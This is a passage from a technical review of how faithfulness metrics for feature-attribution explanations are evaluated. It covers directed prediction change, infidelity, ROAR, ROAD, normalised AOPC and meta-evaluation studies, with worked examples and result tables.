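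Images raise a further problem because each step replaces thousands of values at once. Iselborn and colleagues add up the attributions and the displacements in the block separately, then multiply the signs of the two sums. Suppose a block has two features with slopes 3 and 1 and displacements −1 and 2. Both sums are positive, which predicts a fall in the score, but replacing the block raises it by 1. The step therefore counts as an error although both slopes are exact. Multiplying each attribution by its own displacement before adding would instead give −3 + 2 = −1, which correctly predicts the rise. Iselborn and colleagues say that conflicting directions within a block are probably one reason their metric works less well on images.

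On curved functions, directed prediction change can fail even with a single feature. Suppose the score is (x − 1)², with x = 1.5 and a baseline of 0. The slope at the input is 1, so lowering x slightly lowers the score. But moving x to 0 raises the score from 0.25 to 1, so the metric marks the correct slope as wrong. Correcting for direction doesn't make the perturbation smaller. Iselborn and colleagues suggest replacing the baseline with small local changes in future work, mainly to avoid unfamiliar inputs. Moving every feature by the same small amount would also remove the problem of unequal distances.

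### The evidence for the new metric

Iselborn and colleagues tested directed prediction change on the same two credit models and two skin-image models, again comparing Integrated Gradients with and without multiplication by the input. On the credit data, the earlier result reversed, and the version without multiplication scored better. DeepLiftSHAP showed the same pattern. On the skin images, the shift was in the same direction but smaller.

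The methods' results overlapped more for the neural networks than for the linear models. Random numbers generally ranked below most attribution methods. That is a useful minimum requirement for any metric, but meeting it doesn't show that the metric can distinguish a good local explanation from a mediocre one.

Their main argument is that directed prediction change agrees with infidelity. They computed the rank correlation between the two metrics over all settings of all methods, treating LIME separately because it has so many. A negative correlation means the metrics agree, because low infidelity and high directed prediction change are both good. They also counted the settings in the Pareto set, meaning those that no other setting matches or beats on both metrics.

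| Model | Correlation without LIME | Correlation for LIME alone | LIME settings in the Pareto set | Pareto set expected for unrelated metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 | 9 of 729 | about 7 |
| Credit, network | −0.42 | 0.70 | 21 of 729 | about 7 |
| Skin images, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 | 11 of 1,536 | about 8 |
| Skin images, network | −0.42 | −0.64 | 13 of 1,536 | about 8 |

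The correlations without LIME have the right sign on all four models but are moderate. They are computed from 46 settings for each credit model and 62 for each image model, and several of these settings give the same attribution on the linear models.

For LIME alone, the two metrics agree well on two models, are almost unrelated on the third and clearly disagree on the fourth. Iselborn and colleagues are mistaken to take the small Pareto sets as a sign of strong agreement about the best settings. Perfect agreement would leave a single setting in the Pareto set, but even two metrics that ranked N settings independently would leave only 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N on average, which is about 7 for 729 settings and 8 for 1,536. All four observed sets are larger than that.

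No independent test of directed prediction change seems to have appeared by December 2026, so these experiments are the only evidence about it.

### Validating one metric against another

Iselborn and colleagues validate their metric against infidelity, but where the two disagree they conclude that infidelity is wrong. If infidelity is unreliable, agreement with it is weak support for the new metric, but if it is reliable, a correlation of 0.70 in the wrong direction counts against the new metric. To hold both positions, they need an independent reason to trust one metric over the other where the two disagree, and they give two such reasons.

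The first concerns LIME settings with regularisation so strong that every attribution is close to zero. Infidelity ranked these settings worst on all four models, while directed prediction change gave them values near zero. Iselborn and colleagues say their metric is more appropriate because it ranks such uninformative explanations towards the bottom, but their plots don't support this. On the credit network, the directed values for LIME run from about −0.00025 to 0.00005, so a value near zero is close to the top of the range. Their remaining argument is that users can easily recognise a blank explanation, whereas a wrong one may look plausible. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't show which metric measures faithfulness better.

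The second reason concerns the linear model for skin images, where infidelity favoured LIME settings that fill removed patches with the dataset's average colour, while directed prediction change favoured those that use the average colour of the explained image. Iselborn and colleagues argue that the image's own average is closer to the input and so better reflects local behaviour. But a linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so there is no separate local behaviour for a closer replacement to capture.

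Linear models avoid this circularity because their true slopes are known. Iselborn and colleagues could have measured how far each LIME explanation was from the model's weights (summed over patches where necessary) and checked which metric followed that distance more closely. For a linear score with independent noise on every feature, infidelity is this distance, up to a constant. Directed prediction change uses only the order and signs of the attributions, so it would give (400, 3, 2, 1) the same perfect result as (4, 3, 2, 1).

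Infidelity has its own weakness on images, though. The natural baseline is an explanation that predicts no change at all, and the nearly blank LIME explanations come close to it. On the skin-image network, LIME's infidelity values run from about 0.000639 to 0.0006405, so the best setting is only about 0.2 percent better than the nearly blank ones. The small difference is understandable, since LIME gives one number to a whole patch while the noise changes each pixel separately. A correlation with values this close together provides little evidence for or against another metric. Iselborn and colleagues also blame the narrow spread for some of the disagreement, though they take it as support for their own metric.

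### What the speedup depends on

Iselborn and colleagues also claim that directed prediction change is faster than infidelity. On the skin-image network, infidelity took 4,925 seconds on average, with 640 model evaluations per explanation, while directed prediction change took 594 seconds, with 40 evaluations. That makes it 8.3 times as fast by the mean and 9.9 times by the median. Directed prediction change also gives the same score every time, while infidelity varies with the random sample. When they drew repeated samples from one pool of 640 perturbations, the uncertainty ranges of different methods' infidelity scores overlapped strongly, even though reusing the pool makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

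A repeatable answer can still be wrong, as the examples with unequal distances show. Testing every method on the same random perturbations also avoids some of the sampling noise in the comparison, because much of it then affects all the methods alike.

Sharing perturbations also reduces computation when many explanations of the same image are compared. The perturbations for infidelity don't depend on the attribution, so an evaluator can run the model on 640 altered copies of an image once, store the results and use them for every explanation of that image. In directed prediction change, each attribution has its own removal order and needs its own 40 evaluations. Directed prediction change therefore needs far less computation for a single explanation, but the two metrics need the same number of evaluations at 16 explanations per image. For the 1,536 LIME settings that Iselborn and colleagues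 compared on each image model, directed prediction change needs up to 61,440 evaluations per image, against 640 for infidelity with stored results.

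## What else moves the score besides the quality of the explanation?

Even a metric that suits the attribution can mislead, because the score also depends on how the evaluator removes features and how the model combines features and reacts to damaged inputs. These factors affect both slopes and contributions. Some only stretch or shrink the scores, which does little harm when comparing several methods on one model, but others can rank a worse explanation above a better one.

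### The replacement value

Replacing a black pixel with a black baseline leaves the input unchanged, however much the model relies on that pixel. Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking of two attributions, because it can change which feature contributes most, as in the investor example.

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, found such a reversal on a photograph of a flamingo. They compared attribution maps from RISE and Grad-CAM for the image classifier ResNet-50. RISE averages the classifier's output over thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, while Grad-CAM uses gradients to combine the feature maps of an inner layer. They replaced pixels in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant. RISE had the larger area over the perturbation curve when the replacement pixels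 came from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, but Grad-CAM had the larger area when they were a constant colour that the network's preprocessing turns into zeros.

Two common precautions don't prevent this. One is to choose a neutral baseline, for which the model gives the class a probability near zero, but both replacements roughly met that condition. The other is to use the same baseline for the test as for the attribution, but RISE built its map with the constant colour and still lost when the test used that colour.

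A single photograph can't show how common such reversals are. The broadest evidence comes from a 2025 paper on time series, in which Šimić and colleagues tested 23 replacement methods on 12 attribution methods, five network architectures and five datasets. No replacement was best in every case, and the most suitable one depended on both the data and what the model had learned. The choice of replacement mattered more than the number of time steps removed at once. With an unsuitable replacement, the predicted probability could fall from 1 to 0 within two steps, whether the evaluator removed the most or the least relevant features first.

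They recommend using several replacements and giving more weight to those that separate relevant from irrelevant features well. Each replacement produces a ranking of the attribution methods, weighted by the square of the highest index that any method reaches with it. In their illustration, occlusion ranks first with random noise as the replacement, with an index of 0.049, while Integrated Gradients ranks first with the average of the series, with an index of 0.451. The second ranking gets about 84 times as much weight, so Integrated Gradients ranks first overall.

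This protects against replacements that destroy every input equally, but it can also reinforce a bias. If a replacement happens to favour one family of methods, it raises that family's index, which then gives more weight to the ranking that favours it.

The effect of a replacement may also differ between classes. Suppose a classifier distinguishes flat signals from signals with a spike. Replacing values with zeros erases a spike but hardly changes a flat signal, so the same attribution method could score well on one class and poorly on the other. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) raises this problem, and *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* studies it with synthetic series where the positions of the relevant features are known.

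### Inputs the model has never seen

A classifier learns from intact photographs. If an evaluator greys out half of one, the score may drop sharply because the picture is now unlike anything in the training data, even if the missing pixels didn't matter. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with the average colour. The accuracy of the network ResNet-50 fell from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent. When they trained new copies of the network on photographs with the same kind of damage, accuracy was 63.5 percent. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to recognise most of the objects, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

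Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels in all of them, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. A better attribution should cause a larger drop in accuracy. On this test, the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than ranking pixels at random, while VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did much better.

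Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each combination of 18 methods, five levels of removal and three datasets, for a total of 1,350 training runs. A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the attributions describe.

Their own demonstration on artificial data shows why this matters. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label. When Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first, the original model quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until the informative features began to go. The original model did rely on the 12. All 16 features share a source of noise, so a least-squares model, the kind they used, gives weight to the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining was wrong, but ROAR correctly identified the features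 that the task requires, not all the features that the model used.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also question the usual argument for retraining. They point out that with a single trained model, the cause of a changed prediction is clear, since the evaluator replaced some features and nothing else. They worry instead that the training data don't determine how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs, so the response may depend on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. Suppose a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an evaluator replaces the word with a placeholder for missing text. The test then depends on the model's output for the placeholder alone, an input that never appeared in the sentiment data.

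They solve this by training the model on incomplete inputs. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label and 50 to 95 percent of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points. Unlike ROAR, this method lets the evaluator test explanations of the model that makes the predictions. It doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a finished model, though, because the extra training would change that model.

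The extra training also changed which explanation method scored better. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues measured sufficiency, the fall in confidence when the model is given only the selected words, so lower is better. With ordinary models, LIME scored 20.0 points and Anchors, which searches for a small set of words that almost always fixes the prediction, scored 11.9. With models trained on incomplete inputs, LIME scored 27.1 and Anchors 31.0. Part of this reversal may reflect a real change in how good the explanations are, since the two kinds of model may rely on different words.

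More realistic replacements don't always make the score more reliable. Hase and colleagues also filled the gaps with likely words from a language model, and accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best replacement. They take lower accuracy as a sign that inputs are further from the training data. But a likely word can also change the meaning of a sentence, in which case the model's new answer may be correct.

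A comparison can still be useful when the inputs are strange. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimated how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the damage itself. They blurred pixels in the order given by the attribution map of another, randomly chosen image. Because that map is unrelated to the image being blurred, they took any difference between its most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first accuracy losses to come from the pattern of damage. Adding this difference to the least-relevant-first loss under the image's own map gives an upper limit on the effect of the damage.

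With 20 percent of the pixels blurred, the limit was small enough to rank four methods for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. SmoothGrad did best, and all four beat a random order. The estimate assumes that a map borrowed from another image causes as much damage, on average, as the image's own map. Hooker and colleagues had found that the plain gradient did no better than a random order for the same architecture and dataset, so whether the gradient beats a random order depends on how the evaluator handles strange inputs.

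### The shape of the removed region

Retraining can also distort the score, because the new model can learn from the shape of the gaps left by removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map marks the object, so the evaluator removes pixels on that side. A retrained model can find the answer by looking for the gap. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

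They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the mask that records which pixels are missing and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is what the evaluator wants to measure, the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask, and the last term is the part of that information that the altered image doesn't already reveal. If every missing pixel has the same recognisable colour, the whole mask can be recovered from the image, so the last term is zero and all the class information in the mask leaks into the left side.

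Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A network given only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images.

Their alternative to ROAR, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels hard to recognise. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12, and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

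Rong and colleagues found that the new filling changed the ranking of Integrated Gradients and three variants that combine its results over noisy copies of the image. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant colour and retrained the model, the SmoothGrad variant was the worst of the four if they removed the most relevant pixels first and the best if they removed the least relevant first. With the new filling, it was the best in both orders. Across all eight methods they tested, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

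ROAD also needs no retraining. With the new filling, rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. However, ROAD has a narrower range of uses, because the filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, and the columns of a credit record, for example, have no neighbours in this sense.

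ROAD doesn't completely remove the influence of shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two kinds of random removal. The retrained models were right 71 percent of the time when half of each image was erased as scattered pixels, but only 28 percent of the time when half was erased as a single rectangle. Neither kind of removal uses any information about the model, so a method whose map has large connected patches can score better for that reason alone.

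They then blurred the attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. This evidence is less clear than the evidence from the rectangles, since blurring can average out noise and make a map more accurate. ROAD probably favours connected patches because its filling can restore an isolated pixel from its neighbours but has little nearby information to use in the middle of a large gap. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are along with the scores, but they don't advise against either test.

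### Features that can replace each other

Redundant features can mislead a removal test even if the replacement is harmless and the model has seen incomplete inputs. Consider three features that are each 0 or 1, and the score

s = 0.8 · (x₁ OR x₂) + 0.2 · x₃

The bracket is the larger of x₁ and x₂, as in the earlier example of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. At the input (1, 1, 1) the score is 1. Removing either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the score unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. The table shows the drop from the original score after each removal.

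| Attribution | Values for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Removal order | Drops | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0.2 | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 0.47 |
| All the credit to x₁ | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.40 |
| Random order (expected) | | any | | 0.49 |

Occlusion correctly measures the effect of removing each feature alone, but it scores slightly below a random order. Giving all the credit to x₁ gives the worst possible result, even though x₁ and x₃ are enough to keep the prediction at 1. Someone who wants a short list of features that justify the prediction would prefer this attribution to one that puts x₃ first. Redundancy can therefore reverse the ranking of two attributions.

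Retraining doesn't solve the problem of redundant features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under ROAR may not fall until every feature in a redundant group has been removed. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal because a sudden fall would reveal such a group.

### Limits set by the model

In the OR example, every attribution must score between 0.40 and 0.60. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows that these limits vary widely between models. It uses the same mean drop as the table above and four features that are all 1, with a baseline of 0. Every model below has a score of 1 at this input.

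| Model | Lowest possible mean drop | Highest possible mean drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The exact contributions score higher on the second linear model (0.90) than on the first (0.75) only because the second concentrates its weight on one feature. The best possible explanation of the OR model scores lower than the worst possible explanation of the AND model. A low starting probability also limits the score because, as Brunke and colleagues note, an image that starts at 0.4 can't drop as far as one that starts at 0.9.

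Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each result to the range that is possible for that model and input:

normalised score = (mean drop − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

(Their printed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but their algorithm subtracts the lowest.) In the OR example, Shapley values now score 1, occlusion scores 0.33, and the attribution that credits only x₁ scores 0.

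They find the exact limits by trying every removal order, which is feasible only for short inputs, since 12 features already have 479 million orders. But the score at each step depends only on which features are missing, so an evaluator could instead store the model's output for each of the 4,096 possible sets and search those.

For longer texts, the paper uses beam search, which builds the orders one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of its datasets, but a set of news articles needed 1,000, possibly because some words there matter only in combination. When five were kept, a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took about ten minutes. The search can miss the best order, which makes the estimated range too narrow.

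On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven earlier studies that compared such scores across models. Some claimed that a training strategy or a new architecture made models easier to explain faithfully. Edin and colleagues didn't repeat the studies with normalised scores, so those conclusions may still be true, but the original comparisons no longer support them.

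Normalisation can't change how attribution methods rank on a single model and input, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. It can change their ranking when scores are averaged over many inputs, since each input has its own range, but it rarely did. For most-relevant-first removal, the rank correlation between original and normalised results was 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods and 0.25 to 0.93 for models. The model's limits can therefore change which model scores better, but they mostly just rescale the scores when methods are compared.

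Comparisons of models remain common. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) compare Grad-CAM maps for two brain-tumour classifiers. They trained one of these to produce consistent maps when an image is flipped or cropped. This classifier did better on insertion (0.78 against 0.73), the ordinary one did better on deletion (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better), and both scored 0.57 on a test that removes whole regions. They reasonably conclude that the special training brought no consistent gain in faithfulness. Even if all three scores had agreed, the two classifiers might have had different limits on the scores they could reach.

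Normalising the score doesn't remove the other distortions, and unfamiliar inputs can even affect the limits used to normalise it. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words to find the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the best sets lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models, but only 31.6 in models trained on incomplete inputs. They suggest that large drops are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar. The highest possible score may therefore partly reflect how badly the model handles incomplete text.

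### Unequal amounts of removal

A perturbation curve removes the same number of features at each step for every method, but some newer tests for language models don't. One test scales the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, keeps each word with a probability equal to its scaled attribution, and measures how far the model's next-word predictions move. A matching test removes each word with that probability instead. Both use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order, and they were meant to produce less unnatural inputs than deleting whole groups of words.

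Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the average attribution then sets the expected share of words that the test keeps or removes. For example, an attribution of 0.99 for every word doesn't distinguish the words that matter from the rest, yet it does well on both tests. The first keeps almost the whole text, so the prediction changes little, and the second removes almost everything, so the prediction changes a lot. An uninformative attribution can therefore score better than an informative one with a lower average.

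To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's attributions to a power α, which they choose so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the attribution of word i. Suppose one method gives three words attributions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first test would keep 60 percent of the words on average for one method and 42 percent for the other. Each value in the second list is the square of the one in the first, so the correction makes the lists identical for any target, and both methods get the same expected score. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets between 0 and 1 and report the area under the resulting curve.

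The Grad-ELLM paper applied the corrected tests to versions of Llama and Mistral, two families of language models that generate text one token at a time. Grad-ELLM, the gradient-based method it introduces, did well when the test removed the words with high attributions, but no method consistently did best when the test kept them. The paper also ran a version of the tests that holds the model's attention weights at their original values, because removing a word can otherwise change how much the model draws on the remaining ones.

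The correction equalises the expected number of words removed, but not the amount of information removed. Removing "the" from a film review counts the same as removing "terrible". The bird photographs show how much the information lost can vary even when the amount removed is the same. Song and colleagues erased the same area as scattered pixels and as a rectangle, and accuracy fell by very different amounts.

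## Which metrics can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one in tests?

Because a score depends on much besides the explanation, researchers have begun to test the metrics themselves. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) show the need for this in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They explained a digit classifier's predictions with several attribution methods and scored the explanations with different faithfulness metrics, including pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation. The gradient method ranked first or last depending on the metric.

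Hedström and colleagues conclude that without correct explanations to compare with, researchers can't check such a metric's validity (whether it measures what it should). They can still check its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). Other researchers have tried to get closer to validity by comparing explanations with random numbers or by building cases where they know the answer.

### Consistency from image to image

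Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their method from psychological testing. They treat each image as a rater who ranks the attribution methods, and measure how well the raters agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The value is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable.

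They trained one network on CIFAR-10, and it classified 86 percent of the test images correctly. They ranked four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images. The table gives the values of alpha. For the two areas, they removed 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels.

| Metric | Pixels replaced by the mean | Pixels replaced by random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Area over the curve, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 |
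| Area over the curve, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Correlation between attributions and single-pixel effects | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Even the best value is well below 0.65, and it falls to 0.37 without the edge detector, which most images ranked low.

The two removal orders also produced nearly opposite rankings. With mean replacement, gradient times input ranked first in most-relevant-first order and last in least-relevant-first order. The best methods in least-relevant-first order were the edge detector, which doesn't use the model, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. Edge detection gives low values to large patches of even colour, and replacing those with the mean removes little information.

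Gradient times input and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, had a different problem. Their lowest values belong to pixels that count against the class, so removing those pixels should raise the score. But the network was already more than 99 percent confident on 59 percent of the images, so their scores could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80 percent, both methods did better than removing pixels in random order.

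Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics with each other across images. For SHAP, the areas in the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77. A large area is good in most-relevant-first order but bad in least-relevant-first order, so SHAP tended to do badly by one metric on the images where it did well by the other. This is probably because some predictions collapse whichever pixels the evaluator removes.

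Low consistency is a serious problem for vetting a single explanation, but it matters less for comparing averages, which were very precise over 10,000 images. Tomsett and colleagues argue that a valid metric must be reliable, but even a perfect metric would rank methods inconsistently if different methods were best on different images. Consistency also doesn't show that a metric is valid, since ranking heatmaps by file size might give nearly the same order every time.

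A test on one network and one dataset can show only that such problems occur. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, extended the work to eight datasets and 14 metrics. They confirmed that the metrics seem to measure different properties, and found that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another. They therefore advise developers to rerun the metrics for each application. Some disagreement between metrics is expected, because removing the most relevant pixels tests only the top of the ranking and removing the least relevant tests only the bottom.

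### Telling an explanation from random numbers

A useful metric should at least give a real explanation a better score than random numbers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measure how often this happens. They define the diagnosticity of a metric F as

D(F) = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

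To estimate it, they needed pairs of explanations in which u is more faithful than v. They took u from an attribution method and made v by giving each word a random number. The methods were LIME, the removal of single words, and two versions each of the gradient and Integrated Gradients. They drew 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two models.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average model runs per explanation |
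|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so even comprehensiveness gets only about halfway from guessing to perfection. For the metric in the last row, removing a single word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually get the same value. A tie counts as a failure, so the result doesn't mean that the metric usually scores random numbers higher.

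Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because both have high diagnosticity and need few model runs. The two metrics clearly need few runs, but the evidence for their high diagnosticity is weaker. Chan and colleagues prove that if a share ε of the explanation pairs is mislabeled, the diagnosticity estimate is off by at most ε. But ε is unknown, and if it were only 4 percent, the possible error would exceed the whole gap between the top three metrics.

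The choice of explanations also matters because LIME and single-word removal find important words by deleting them, which is also how comprehensiveness works. The results are averages over all the methods, so they don't show whether a metric can be used to identify good slopes as well as good contributions.

On the four-feature linear model from earlier, the area over the perturbation curve and infidelity would each look excellent or useless depending on which family supplied the explanations. Over the model's 16 inputs, the area over the perturbation curve would score the exact gradient above a random order no more often than below it, while infidelity with small noise would always score the gradient above random numbers. But at input A, infidelity would score standard normal random numbers above the exact contributions almost every time.

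A metric that can tell an explanation from random numbers may still not help a developer, who usually has to choose between two plausible explanations. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations and uses edited models to create the faithful and unfaithful ones, so the unfaithful explanation no longer has to be random. A metric with high diagnosticity can still have the problem of strange inputs, as *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

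When a metric fails this test, the explanations may be at fault. The gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than random on ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, and Hooker and colleagues blamed the two methods. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, blame ROAR because it removes the features with the highest attributions first, so features with large negative attributions remain.

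An image patch that supports the correct class may still get a negative attribution for that class if it supports a rival class more strongly. A retrained model can still use the patch to recognise the object. In one example with Integrated Gradients, Cai and colleagues ranked features by the magnitude of their attributions, ignoring sign, and removed 90 percent of the features. The retrained model's accuracy was 6 percent lower than after random removal. They recommend keeping the top features rather than removing them, because redundant features can also leak information.

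### Disturbing the inputs to a metric

Hedström and colleagues' framework, MetaQuantus, tests metrics without requiring anyone to decide which explanations are faithful. It disturbs the input or the model's weights and measures how a metric's scores change. The scores should barely change after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, but should change clearly after a disruptive one, such as randomising the weights. Hedström and colleagues disturb only the input and the model because they can verify the strength of those disturbances from the prediction.

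The two requirements work well together. A metric that returned 5 for every explanation would be stable under minor disturbances but wouldn't react to disruptive ones, while a metric that returned random numbers would fail the stability requirement. Checking a metric against both requirements can expose a badly chosen noise level or an unstable replacement method, even when the correct explanations are unknown.

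But a correct metric can fail the second requirement by not reacting. If an evaluator randomises the weights of a linear model and recomputes the gradient, the new gradient is exactly right for the new weights, so infidelity is correctly 0 both before and after. Passing both requirements wouldn't show that a metric is valid either, since it could respond sensibly to disturbances and still be biased against slopes or contributions.

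### Comparing metrics with known answers

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) created artificial datasets with an exactly known feature distribution in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. To remove a feature, they average the model's output over the values the feature could take given the others. Researchers can only estimate this average on real data, but on these datasets they can compute it, and the Shapley values that depend on it, exactly.

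Their library, XAI-Bench, scores each attribution method by its correlation with exact Shapley values and by four other metrics. The table shows results, averaged over ten trials, for a neural network trained on features with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR estimates Shapley values without assuming that features are independent, MAPLE fits a linear model around the input, L2X selects informative features, and breakDown removes features greedily according to their effect.

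| Metric | Random | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with exact Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.014 | −0.127 |
| Correlation with single-feature effects | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.535 | 0.562 |
| ROAR | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.329 |
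| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.126 |

The correlation with single-feature effects ranks the best four methods in the same order as the Shapley values do. Monotonicity, here the share of steps at which the added feature matters no more than the next, hardly separates any method from random numbers. It ranks breakDown first, although breakDown has the worst correlation with the Shapley values. Liu and colleagues explain that breakDown's greedy procedure suits what monotonicity measures.

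Infidelity also gives a different ranking from the Shapley values. MAPLE scores best, which makes sense because it fits a linear model around the input and so estimates slopes. L2X comes second, although its attributions have no correlation with the Shapley values. Scale may explain this, since infidelity can favour attributions close to zero.

ROAR does worse on simulated wine ratings, where the model is a decision tree. SHAPR has a correlation of 0.945 with the exact Shapley values, but its ROAR score is 0.549, lower than the 0.698 for random numbers.

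The metric in the first row of the table measures agreement with contributions, so a method that returned perfect slopes would score poorly. The version of Shapley values that averages over likely feature values can even assign a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. To explain why a model refused a loan, Liu and colleagues instead recommend a version that treats the removed features as independent of the rest.

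Other benchmarks check explanations against known slopes. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a common practice, used in the OpenXAI benchmark, of comparing every explanation of a logistic regression with the model's coefficients. They object that this treats the same explanation as correct for every input, whereas a local explanation should depend on the input. That is a good objection if the explanation is meant to give each feature's contribution, but not if it is meant to give slopes, because a linear model's slopes are the same everywhere.

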